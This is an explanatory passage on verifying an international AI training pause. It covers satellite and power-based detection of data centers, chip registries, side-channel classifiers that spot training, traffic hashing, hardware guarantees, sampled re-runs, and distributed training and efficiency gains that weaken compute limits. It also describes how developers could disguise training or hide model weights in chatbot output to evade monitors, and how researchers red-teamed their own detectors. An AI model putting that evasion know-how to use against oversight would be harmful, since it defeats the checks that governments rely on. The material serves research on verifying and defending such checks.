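Satellite images can reveal a data center without the other country's permission, mostly through its cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a facility with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but has to get rid of about 10 MW of heat. At that scale, operators use large chillers or cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a 2,000-square-metre building stands out.

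A facility with 1,000 chips can use air-cooled equipment like that on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centers. It found every facility in his sample above 10 MW and missed the four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But such a test can only use known data centers, so it provides little evidence about sites that a government has tried to hide.

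Thermal images can show whether a known building is active. In December 2025, the satellite company SatVu (2025) published a heat image of a data center in Rockdale, Texas, that showed its cooling systems and substations running. The site belonged to a bitcoin mining company, and heat alone would not distinguish it from a site that trains AI.

Analysts learn more by combining images with documents. Epoch AI searches for large data centers using satellite pictures, permits and company statements. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's note on one site, where the turbines looked connected and little construction remained. From this and earlier posts by Elon Musk, Epoch concluded that 110,000 Nvidia chips were running there. Epoch would not have such posts to work from if an owner were trying to hide a site.

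Electricity records are another source of evidence, if the utility cooperates. Most commercial buildings use more power by day than at night, while a data center's demand stays high and nearly constant, but cold stores, telephone exchanges and some factories have a similar pattern. A 10 MW load is unusual enough to investigate, but millions of mid-size commercial customers use about as much power as a site with 100 chips. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

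Koopmanschap and Barten grade detection methods for sites of four sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip), and give separate grades for sites whose owners are trying to hide them. Nobody seems to have published a convincing probability of detection for each size of site.

| Method | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites, no concealment | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
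| Satellites, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Aircraft, no concealment | Works | Works | Partly works | Fails |
| Aircraft, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Power records, no concealment | Works | Partly works | Partly works | Fails |
| Power records, concealment | Partly works | Fails | Fails | Fails |

These grades are for each method on its own, and Koopmanschap and Barten say their figures for concealment are very uncertain. In the earlier example, the grades suggest that satellites would probably spot a single 40 MW site if its owner didn't try to hide it, but would probably miss ten 4 MW sites.

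Equipment purchases can reveal a data center before it opens. Baker suggests monitoring sales of the equipment used to build and run data centers, which might include large transformers and chillers. He also warns that a developer could hide extra chips inside a declared data center, in a secret room or in an area that supposedly has no chips. Inspectors would then need the right to look beyond the declared floor plan, and satellite images could reveal unreported construction.

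Human sources may be more useful than satellite images. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among its six main layers of verification, and treats satellite images only as a supplement. Every site needs people to install and repair its chips, so ten small sites probably involve more people than one large one. But a site with a few dozen loyal staff might never produce an informant, and an intelligence agency that learns of such a site may be unwilling to reveal how it found out.

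A government with such a suspicion can demand a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a site it names, whether or not the owner has declared it. Under the proposal described in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), either the United States or China could demand one or pick sites at random. Random visits are practical only when the list of candidates is short. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which a large inspectorate could visit in a year or two. The same estimate puts the number above 0.1 MW at 10,000 to 30,000, not counting buildings that nobody has labelled as data centers.

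Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centers, although they would do both. Several small data centers can increasingly work as one, but their chips all come from the same few factories.

### Chips sold before a registry begins

A registry can track new chips from the factory, but its first inventory also depends on finding the millions that owners already have. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China, without naming the owners, and about 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. The buildings are even harder to find, and Epoch's public search for large data centers has located only about 15% of the total.

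Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remainder, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. These would be hard to hide in one place because, at 1.4 kW each, they would draw 1,400 MW, more than Colossus 2. They would be much harder to find if they were spread over 350 sites of 4 MW. Together, the chips could do about 34 runs of 10^26 FLOP at once.

The first inventory would therefore have to be extremely accurate. The 29,000 chips in the example are 0.14% of the world total, if all chips are treated as equal to an H100. MIRI expects that governments would find "a very large percentage" of existing chips at the start of an agreement, leaving little room to cheat. But even finding 99% would leave about 200,000 chips missing, enough for seven such runs at once.

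A government might also set chips aside once it saw an agreement coming. The AI Futures Project estimated how much compute China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, assuming China began a year before a deal and the United States competently carried out the policies in Plan A, the group's proposal for slowing AI development. The estimate, quoted by a reader in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, was 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute, with 80% confidence. That would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips, based on Epoch's count. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains very uncertain.

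If the registry recorded every new chip, a hidden stock would at least stop growing. Its owner couldn't openly replace chips that failed, and inspectors could focus on finding a fixed number of old ones. Until a registry exists, more chips reach buyers every month without a record that inspectors could later use. Governments could start recording sales before they agree on a pause, which would leave fewer unrecorded chips to search for afterwards.

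## Can inspectors tell what a declared data center is computing?

A developer can register all its chips, let inspectors count them and still break a pause, because the chips that train models can also run finished models, carry out scientific simulations and render video. A site with 680,000 chips, about the size of Colossus 2, could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days using only 4% of them. Inspectors would see the same building and number of chips, and much the same electricity bill, whether or not the run took place.

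Inspectors could read the developer's code and job records to learn what a data center is computing, but companies guard their code closely and the records could be false. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to judge what the chips are computing from the outside, or to check the records without revealing their contents.

### Recognising training by its power use

When a chip runs a finished model, it does only a forward pass, which turns an input into an output. Training adds a backward pass and then a weight update. The backward pass calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and it takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's power draw dips briefly. This dip is one of the clearest signs of training.

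In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current while the chip trained or ran one of 17 open-weight models, or did one of 25 tasks unrelated to AI. They fitted a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort data. It distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among its examples.

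Nvidia's chips also report their own power draw, temperature and memory use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) sampled nine such readings once a second on nine types of chip and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. The method needs no new sensors, but a developer who controls the software could send inspectors fake readings. Inspectors would need tamper-resistant hardware to prevent this, whereas they could own and guard an external probe.

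Both teams also tried to fool their own classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari spent five rounds inventing disguises and refitting their classifier to catch them. On kinds of disguise it had not seen, it caught at least 90% of the training in 15 cases out of 20, but its accuracy on the hardest ones was between 43% and 87%. Mixing small training updates into a stream of ordinary inference worked best against both classifiers. Gargiulo and Kulp's caught only 48% to 88% of such traces until they added a rule that detects the dip itself, which raised the figure to at least 98%. They wrote that rule for this disguise, and a developer who knew about the rule might find another disguise.

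Disguises also waste computing power. The four that Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed training by 28% to 69%, so a developer would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as many chips to finish on time.

Another approach is to record permitted work and treat anything that looks different as suspicious. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) fitted a monitor only to recordings of inference and idle time on one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, including training disguised in five ways that were absent from those recordings. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

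At that rate, a site with 680,000 chips would produce about 77,000 false alarms an hour, though one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. A large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, but inspectors would still need a rule for deciding which alarms to investigate.

Inspectors would also have to control what the chips do during the original recording of permitted work. Kimpson mixed 18 windows of training into the 340 that set the alarm threshold, as a dishonest developer might, and the monitor stopped detecting one of the hidden runs. It still raised no alarms during declared work and flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so neither normal operation nor a test with an openly run training job would have exposed the problem.

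### Measuring the whole building

Installing a meter on a large data center's power supply would be much easier than fitting a probe to every chip, but the meter would measure only the chips' combined power draw. In a frontier training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, so their combined draw rises and falls about once a second.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham designed a detector for this rhythm that needs only two meter readings a second (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026). The rhythm drifts when hardware overheats or one slow chip holds up the others, so the detector uses a technique that sonar operators use to follow a tone as its pitch changes. In simulations, the detector identified at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

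Only one of the eight simulated disguises, varying the amount of work in each training step to an extreme degree, defeated the detector, hiding the training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87% of the runs. In small training experiments, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result.

These numbers are encouraging, but they come from simulated power data. In the simulated data center, the main job used 90% of the peak computing power, and smaller training jobs ran in the background even when the developer was innocent. The results suggest that inspectors could tell whether a building's *main* job is training, but they don't show that anyone would notice a forbidden run on 4% of the chips. Separate meters on each section of the building would probably help. Work other than training can also trigger the detector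 if it has a regular cycle.

The slower meter is better for secrecy. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks in which researchers recovered a model's architecture, and even its weights, from physical signals such as magnetic fields. A meter that takes two readings a second should reveal much less about a model than their probe, which took ten million. But their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one sample in 256, so inspectors could perhaps run the chip probes at a lower sampling rate too.

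### How much work a power meter can miss

Inspectors could also look at total energy use instead of the pattern. Every operation uses energy, so a developer that used far more electricity than its declared work needs would have to explain the excess. But the energy per operation depends on the chip's voltage, the format in which it stores numbers and even the numbers it multiplies, all of which the developer controls.

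Suppose honest work can use anything from 1.5 to 2 joules per trillion operations. Inspectors then have to accept an energy total based on 2 joules. A developer that does the declared work at 1.5 joules has half a joule left over for every trillion operations. At the same efficiency, that is enough for a third of a trillion hidden operations, so the developer can do a third more work than it declared.

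*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) derives a general formula for this gap and measures the ranges on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector with a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chips could do at full speed in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a simpler format that the chip processes twice as fast. Real schedules may never reach this upper bound, but the researchers found one that hid at least 41%.

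The bound fell sharply, to 5.9%, in the most restricted case, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work to measure its actual energy use. If the same percentage held for 680,000 H100s, the developer could hide up to 3.4×10^26 operations in 100 days, more than three times the threshold in California's law. A power total is therefore useful for checking other evidence but may be too loose to enforce a limit at a site this large.

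### Limiting the connections between chips

Inspectors could instead make a large training run impractical. Chips used to train a model together have to exchange enormous amounts of data after each step, while chips used to answer customers' questions only need to send out text. Scher and Thiergart consider it especially promising to limit the connections between groups of chips, for example by giving 128 chips fast links among themselves and very slow ones to everything else.

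Suppose such a group, or pod, produces 128,000 tokens a second and each token takes 200 bytes, including its packaging. The pod then needs an outside connection of about 26 megabytes a second. If it were helping to train a model with a trillion weights, it might have to send two terabytes after every step, which would take about 22 hours at that speed, while a step normally takes about a second. A pod working alone would need about 62 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP.

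Besides a fixed pod, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes an adjustable cap on how many chips can connect to each other, or on the total capacity of their connections. The adjustable cap would suit a site permitted to run some larger jobs.

Limiting the bandwidth between pods would reveal almost nothing about a company's models, because inspectors need to see the wiring but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think minor changes to existing equipment would be enough to impose the limit. A developer could defeat it by secretly running an extra cable between pods, so inspectors would have to check the wiring and keep cameras on it. Developers are also learning to train with much less communication, so a limit that leaves plenty of bandwidth for inference might also leave enough for training.

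The limit would do little to restrict post-training. In 100 days, one pod of H100-class chips could do about 4.4×10^23 FLOP, enough to train an existing model of 100 billion weights on roughly 700 billion more tokens. To enforce a pause that covered post-training, inspectors would need a way to see what happens inside each pod.

### Recording network traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that records everything entering and leaving a data center without showing it to the inspectors. The device relies on hashes, which are short strings calculated from data. Changing a single letter of the data changes the hash, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash alone.

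The device would sit between the data center's computers and the outside world. It would hash each message and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the developer stored the messages. Later, the inspectors would pick some of the hashes and demand the matching messages. The developer would send these to a secure facility, where a program would confirm that they matched the hashes and re-run the work to see whether it produced the recorded answers. The inspectors would learn the result without reading the messages.

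Each side might suspect the other of tampering with the device. The design gives the developer a copy of every hash sent to the inspectors, which shows that no secrets are leaving with it. The two sides also generate random numbers jointly, so that neither can choose them. The device uses these numbers to overwrite parts of each message's header where the developer could hide data. It also evens out the timing of messages, which the developer could otherwise use to send hidden data.

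The main weakness is that a developer could train a model and keep it inside the building, where the device would not record it. But the developer would have trouble using that model for customers, because its answers would not match the declared model's when inspectors re-ran the prompts. The design also does not prevent the developer from hiding instructions in the prompts it sends into the data center. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding more taps inside the cluster to capture the data that chips exchange as they calculate. These would reveal more about forbidden training, but would also handle far more sensitive material.

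Their proposal is a detailed design rather than a working product, but they estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Checking outgoing traffic would also make it harder to smuggle a model's weights to an undeclared site. A developer, or a thief, could try to hide pieces of the weights in a chatbot's answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the declared model would have produced those answers. For a one-terabyte model, the paper estimates that this check would lengthen the theft from about one day to more than 200.

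### Chips that report what they ran

The chips could provide the most detailed evidence. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work with two features that already exist in some form. Secure boot makes a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential Computing lets a program run on private data without showing the data to other parties. A chip with both could sign a certificate for each job, stating which code and data the job used and what it produced. To verify a pause, inspectors would also need to know the developer hadn't deleted any certificates, so the approved software would have to record every job.

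The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has already used Confidential Computing in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run safety tests while keeping the material confidential. But a company in a friendly pilot has little reason to attack its own chips, while a government determined to break a pause would own the chips and could take them apart in private.

Baker and colleagues doubt that current chips would withstand this. They mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's certified security modules in 2020. Intel has also reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Software updates can fix some flaws, but a flaw in the physical design may require replacing millions of chips. The United States and China would also each have to worry about what the other's manufacturers had built into the chips.

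A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, puts the security in a separate processor. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), this "guarantee processor" would sit between the AI chip and everything outside it, in the same sealed enclosure. It could read the data and instructions going in and out and compare them with the work the developer had declared. If someone tried to open the enclosure, the processor would erase the secret key it uses to sign its reports, and it could even destroy the chip.

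A simpler enclosure would only show signs of tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers this useful where inspectors can visit the chips and don't need to stop misuse immediately. That could be enough at a declared data center, since a developer would have to open many enclosures to gain much computing power. It would be less suitable for chips that might be moved to a secret site. Even the stronger seals need work, and *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that existing ones may not be enough for an agreement between rival states.

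Engineers could also design the hardware to refuse forbidden work, which would enforce the rule as well as check it. But whoever controlled the permissions could then shut down another country's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

### Re-running a random sample

Inspectors can check a data center's work by repeating some of its calculations later, instead of watching all of them. The developer divides all its work into segments and records the code, data, starting weights and result for each one. It gives the inspectors hashes of these records so that it can't alter them afterwards without being detected. The inspectors choose segments at random, run them again on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer has recorded training as inference, the re-run won't produce the recorded result.

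Even an honest re-run may not match the original exactly, because computers round off numbers. Doing the same additions in a different order can change the last digits, which occasionally changes a word in the output. *DiFR* (2025) handles this for inference by fixing the random choices in advance and comparing each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would produce. In tests, it detected almost perfectly when a provider had substituted a cruder, compressed version of a model, using no more than 300 tokens of output.

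*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a method for checking a training run by dividing it into blocks and re-running them inside a secure part of a chip, allowing for small numerical differences. The developer records the starting state of each block, so inspectors could check one hour of a three-month run without repeating the rest.

The odds are the same as in a search for missing chips. If the developer has falsely declared 1% of its segments, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false declaration (1 − 0.99^300). If each segment is an hour's work for one server, a single server of the same kind could re-run all 300 in less than two weeks.

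The number of checks inspectors need depends on the share of segments that are false, and hardly at all on the size of the record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of segments are false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one. The table applies the same formula to forbidden runs of different sizes at the 680,000-chip site over 100 days. It assumes that all segments are equally large and that re-running a false segment always exposes it.

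| Forbidden run (FLOP) | Share of the site's work | Checks for about 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 43% | 6 |
| 10^26 | 4.3% | 70 |
| 10^25 | 0.43% | 700 |
| 10^24 | 0.043% | 7,000 |

Even 7,000 checks might be feasible. Work left out of the record is a harder problem because inspectors can't sample it. They would have to add up the declared chip-hours and show that too few remained for a forbidden run. A developer could overstate how long its declared jobs took and use the extra time for forbidden training. To catch this, inspectors could compare each job's declared time with its time in the re-run, and use power readings as a further check on the total.

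Baker and colleagues also consider it an unsolved problem to detect code and data that a developer has designed to pass a partial re-run. A successful re-run shows what the chips calculated, but it doesn't show whether the rule allows a job that the developer has labelled safety research.

A re-run requires the developer to hand over the things it most wants to protect. It would need a data center that all parties trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A company might accept a data center run by its own government, but the United States and China would need one that neither could secretly modify.

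### The six layers of Baker and colleagues

Because each method has gaps, Baker and colleagues propose using six "layers" in parallel, each a set of methods that could verify an agreement on its own if fully developed. Their plan covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it would not cover small experiments.

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Owners or manufacturers may break the security |
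| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use and similar readings, combined with re-runs | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | The few people who know may be loyal |
| Staff interviews | Inconsistencies between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, informants and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it |

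The layers are meant to be independent so that one failure doesn't disable several at once. If three layers each had an independent 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it 2.7% of the time. But if all three relied on reports from the same chip, a single flaw in that chip could cause all three to miss the violation.

The six layers are less independent than they appear in the table. Analysing network data and re-running declared work may both require a trusted computing cluster, so compromising that cluster could undermine two layers. Whistleblowing and interviews depend on many of the same employees. But a flaw in a chip doesn't make an engineer less likely to report a violation, so combining technical and human evidence probably gives more protection than adding another sensor.

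Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but many of the answers are still only proposals. They expect that states could evade the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three layers that rely on staff and intelligence need less preparation.

### Test rigs and red teams in 2026

Much of the recent progress has come from researchers who can now experiment on suitable hardware. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, hosts the H200 that Gargiulo, Kulp, and Kimpson used. A team at MATS, a research training program, can also use the platform. Earlier MATS fellows studied how to keep logs for verification without leaking data, and how to identify chips by their physical signals.

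Amodo is also building a larger pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The firm is working separately on packet hashing, power analysis and methods for wiping a chip's memory. Wiping memory could help because an emptied chip can't be holding an undeclared model when a check begins.

The same post describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, which has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the system, controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The red team's independence matters because companies that develop verification technology have an interest in showing that it works. The post gives no results from either project.

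The published results come mainly from small experiments. Gargiulo and Kulp tested one chip, as did Kimpson, whose model had only 168 million weights. Rahman and Tajdari tested up to eight chips at a time and detected at least 99.6% of the training they spread across several chips. This is some evidence that using more chips doesn't make training harder to recognise. But a frontier data center has tens of thousands of servers running different jobs, and a developer there could spend months looking for a way to disguise training. Kimpson did not test an opponent who kept adjusting a disguise to beat the detector.

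### What could be ready within months

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would need years of research and development. But they thought engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG, which would attach to existing chips, in less than two years, though installing it would take longer. The FlexHEG reports of 2025 still described a proposed design, so governments should not count on having it for a pause in 2027.

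Inspectors could count chips, interview staff and fit power meters to buildings right away. The best detector for those meters has been tested only on simulated data, so until someone tries it at a real site, an alarm would justify asking questions but would be weak evidence of a violation. Bandwidth limits need only modest changes to existing equipment, so they could perhaps follow within months at sites whose owners cooperate.

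Inspectors could start re-running samples early if a developer trusted them with its code. For example, a national regulator might begin with American companies, using computers it controls. For rival governments to both accept the method, it would need a trusted facility that doesn't yet exist. A demonstration of Cankaya and colleagues' gateway might be ready within months, but governments would want a red team to attack it before relying on it at large data centers. Chips secure enough to report on a hostile owner will probably take years, and may require replacing many existing chips.

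Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for verification methods that aren't ready. A pause that began in the next few months would therefore have to be more intrusive than one that began after several years of developing those methods. Inspectors would have to spend more time inside data centers and see more of what companies would prefer to keep secret.

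## Do better algorithms and smaller runs defeat limits on computing power?

A limit on training compute weakens over time even if every developer obeys it, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Specialists call this algorithmic efficiency, although better training data also contributes to it. Developers can also improve a model in ways that a limit on one large training run doesn't cover.

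### How a fixed threshold loses force

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after t years. A capability that now needs 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would need 10^26 / 3^2, or about 1.1×10^25 FLOP, after two years if efficiency triples every year, and about 2.8×10^24 if it improves sixfold a year. Even at the threefold rate, a developer could then use a legal run of just under 10^26 FLOP to match what takes about 9×10^26 today.

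The hardware needed shrinks in the same proportion. After two years, the 29,000 chips and 40 MW needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW at the threefold rate, or 800 chips and 1.1 MW at the sixfold rate. Either site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The run would fit on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty leaves unregistered, after nearly seven years at the threefold rate or just over four at the sixfold rate.

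Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, distinguishes two problems. In monitored data centers, developers can eventually train a dangerous model without exceeding the legal limit, and governments can respond by lowering it. But developers also become able to train the model on clusters that nobody monitors, where a lower limit has no effect unless inspectors start watching smaller sites.

### How fast efficiency improves

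The best-known estimate, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency a year. It is based on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025, included post-training, and estimated a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many tests on one scale, estimated about six times with its main method. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites two to six times. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects most of these figures and adds its author's guess of ten times.

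| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Compute needed after two years (FLOP), starting from 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 1.1×10^25 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6× | 2× to 50× | 2.8×10^24 |
| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10× | 2× to 50× | 1×10^24 |
| MIRI, overall guess | 20× | 2× to 200× | 2.5×10^23 |

The last two ranges are 80% intervals, so they would be wider still if their authors had given 95% intervals like the first two.

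The ranges are so wide mainly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, which leaves few models to compare. An estimate based on a single pair of models can be absurd. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well on roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. Test scores can also exaggerate progress if developers train their models to do well on the tests.

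Past rates of algorithmic progress may also be a poor guide to progress during a pause. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10^16. If that trend continued to 10^23 FLOP, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient. If this is right, much of the measured progress came from running a few good designs at ever larger scale, and a pause that stopped runs from growing would slow the efficiency gains too. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the 20,000 figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test improvements in data, which Epoch AI suspects account for much of the progress.

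According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency has also improved threefold a year, "effective" compute has grown 15-fold a year. A freeze on the size of runs, by itself, would leave only the threefold gain. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, progress would continue at roughly 40% of its old speed (log 3 / log 15). With a tenfold yearly efficiency gain, it would continue at about 59% (log 10 / log 50).

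### Training over the internet

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites, if it could get around the enormous amount of data that chips exchange after each training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over a home internet connection, each exchange for a model of 671 billion weights would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

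DiLoCo, a method published in 2023, gets around much of this. Each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites average their changes, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold. The copies diverge between averages, which wastes some of the computation. Going from one site to eight reduces performance about as much as cutting the compute by a third. Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times the compute of a single data center.

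The largest published run using this family of methods is *Covenant-72B* (2026), a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections. *ImportAI 449* (2026) reports about 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model scored about as well as models of similar size trained in data centers, though Import AI compares it to what users had in 2023 or 2024. Another team claims a larger model, with 100 billion weights. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, describes an early run at about 65% of data-center speed, but this is the developer's own figure.

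Training Covenant-72B took 4.8×10^23 FLOP, about a two-hundredth of California's threshold and less than half of even MIRI's proposed limit of 10^24. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that frontier models such as Grok 4 had used about 1,000 times as much compute as the largest training runs distributed over the internet. The compute used in those distributed runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models, so they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch doesn't expect this to happen before 2030, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have completed about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

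A government or wealthy company would not need volunteers to evade a pause. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) simulated such a developer and found that it could exceed the thresholds of MIRI's draft, the EU and California using only sites too small to need registration. The cost rises steeply for the largest runs. The model extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 sites to up to 250 times as many, so it is better evidence that evasion is possible than of what evasion would cost.

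*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that outsiders could become unable to detect frontier training within a decade if these methods keep improving. It cites a more radical sceptic, Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks governments could control it only by controlling computing in general. The runs so far don't support his view, since even the volunteers depended on expensive specialised chips.

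Rahman doesn't expect monitoring internet traffic to help much. He would rather track chips, because a dispersed run wastes compute and so needs more chips than a centralized one. He would also reward whistleblowers and require registration of clusters with a lot of memory, even if they calculate slowly.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. It could let a company stay far below a training limit and still nearly match the performance of a model that had exceeded it. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the stronger model's performance after training with about 3% of the compute.

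The leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, according to an estimate by the think tank IFP reported in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. By the same estimate, distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months. The estimate relies on scarce evidence, including DeepSeek's published distillation experiments.

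Developers can make distillation harder by hiding the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests such measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. But customers who use a model for programming need to see the code it writes and the actions it takes, and a competitor can train on those.

Distillation mostly helps a developer catch up, because a student model has little to learn from a teacher model once the two are equally good. If a pause kept the best models from improving, distillation would help more companies match them but not surpass them. That could still defeat the purpose of the pause if the best existing models were already dangerous.

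### Reinforcement learning and inference

A rule that covers only pre-training leaves out reinforcement learning, which is also easier to spread across many sites because some can generate attempts at practice problems with a slightly outdated copy of the model while others update the weights. In INTELLECT-2, the largest such run that Epoch AI found, more than 800 machines generated attempts for a model with 32 billion weights. Generating the attempts took four times as much compute as the training did.

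Early reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. According to Epoch AI, one estimate is that this improved their results on science and mathematics tests as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. MIRI's draft treaty limits further training of an existing model to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for pre-training.

Developers can also get more from a finished model by letting it work longer on each problem or running many copies at once, neither of which counts as training. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, so restricting inference would mean monitoring far more places. Very long or numerous jobs still need many chips, which would probably keep them in large data centers that inspectors already watch. But software is letting those chips do more work. Epoch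 AI's *AI scaling* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work.

### AI systems that do the research

If AI does the research, efficiency could improve faster without any new chips. METR already attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to help from AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers the extreme case, in which AI recursively improves itself through software alone. It argues that if this process kept accelerating, hardware constraints would no longer stop AI from becoming extremely powerful very quickly.

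Whether efficiency gains accelerate depends on how much progress extra research produces. Economists of AI describe this with a number, r. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. Suppose more efficient software lets the same chips do proportionally more research. If r is 1, efficiency then doubles at a steady rate. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and if r is below 1, each takes more.

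Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Epoch AI's author thinks some are too low because they assume that efficiency improves only threefold a year, but he also thinks they credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, which would make them too high. He leans against a runaway loop but gives about a 15% chance to something like a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year. A capability that took 10^26 FLOP would then take 10^21, which one H100 could finish in about a month, and no system of chip inspections could prevent that.

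### Why compute still matters

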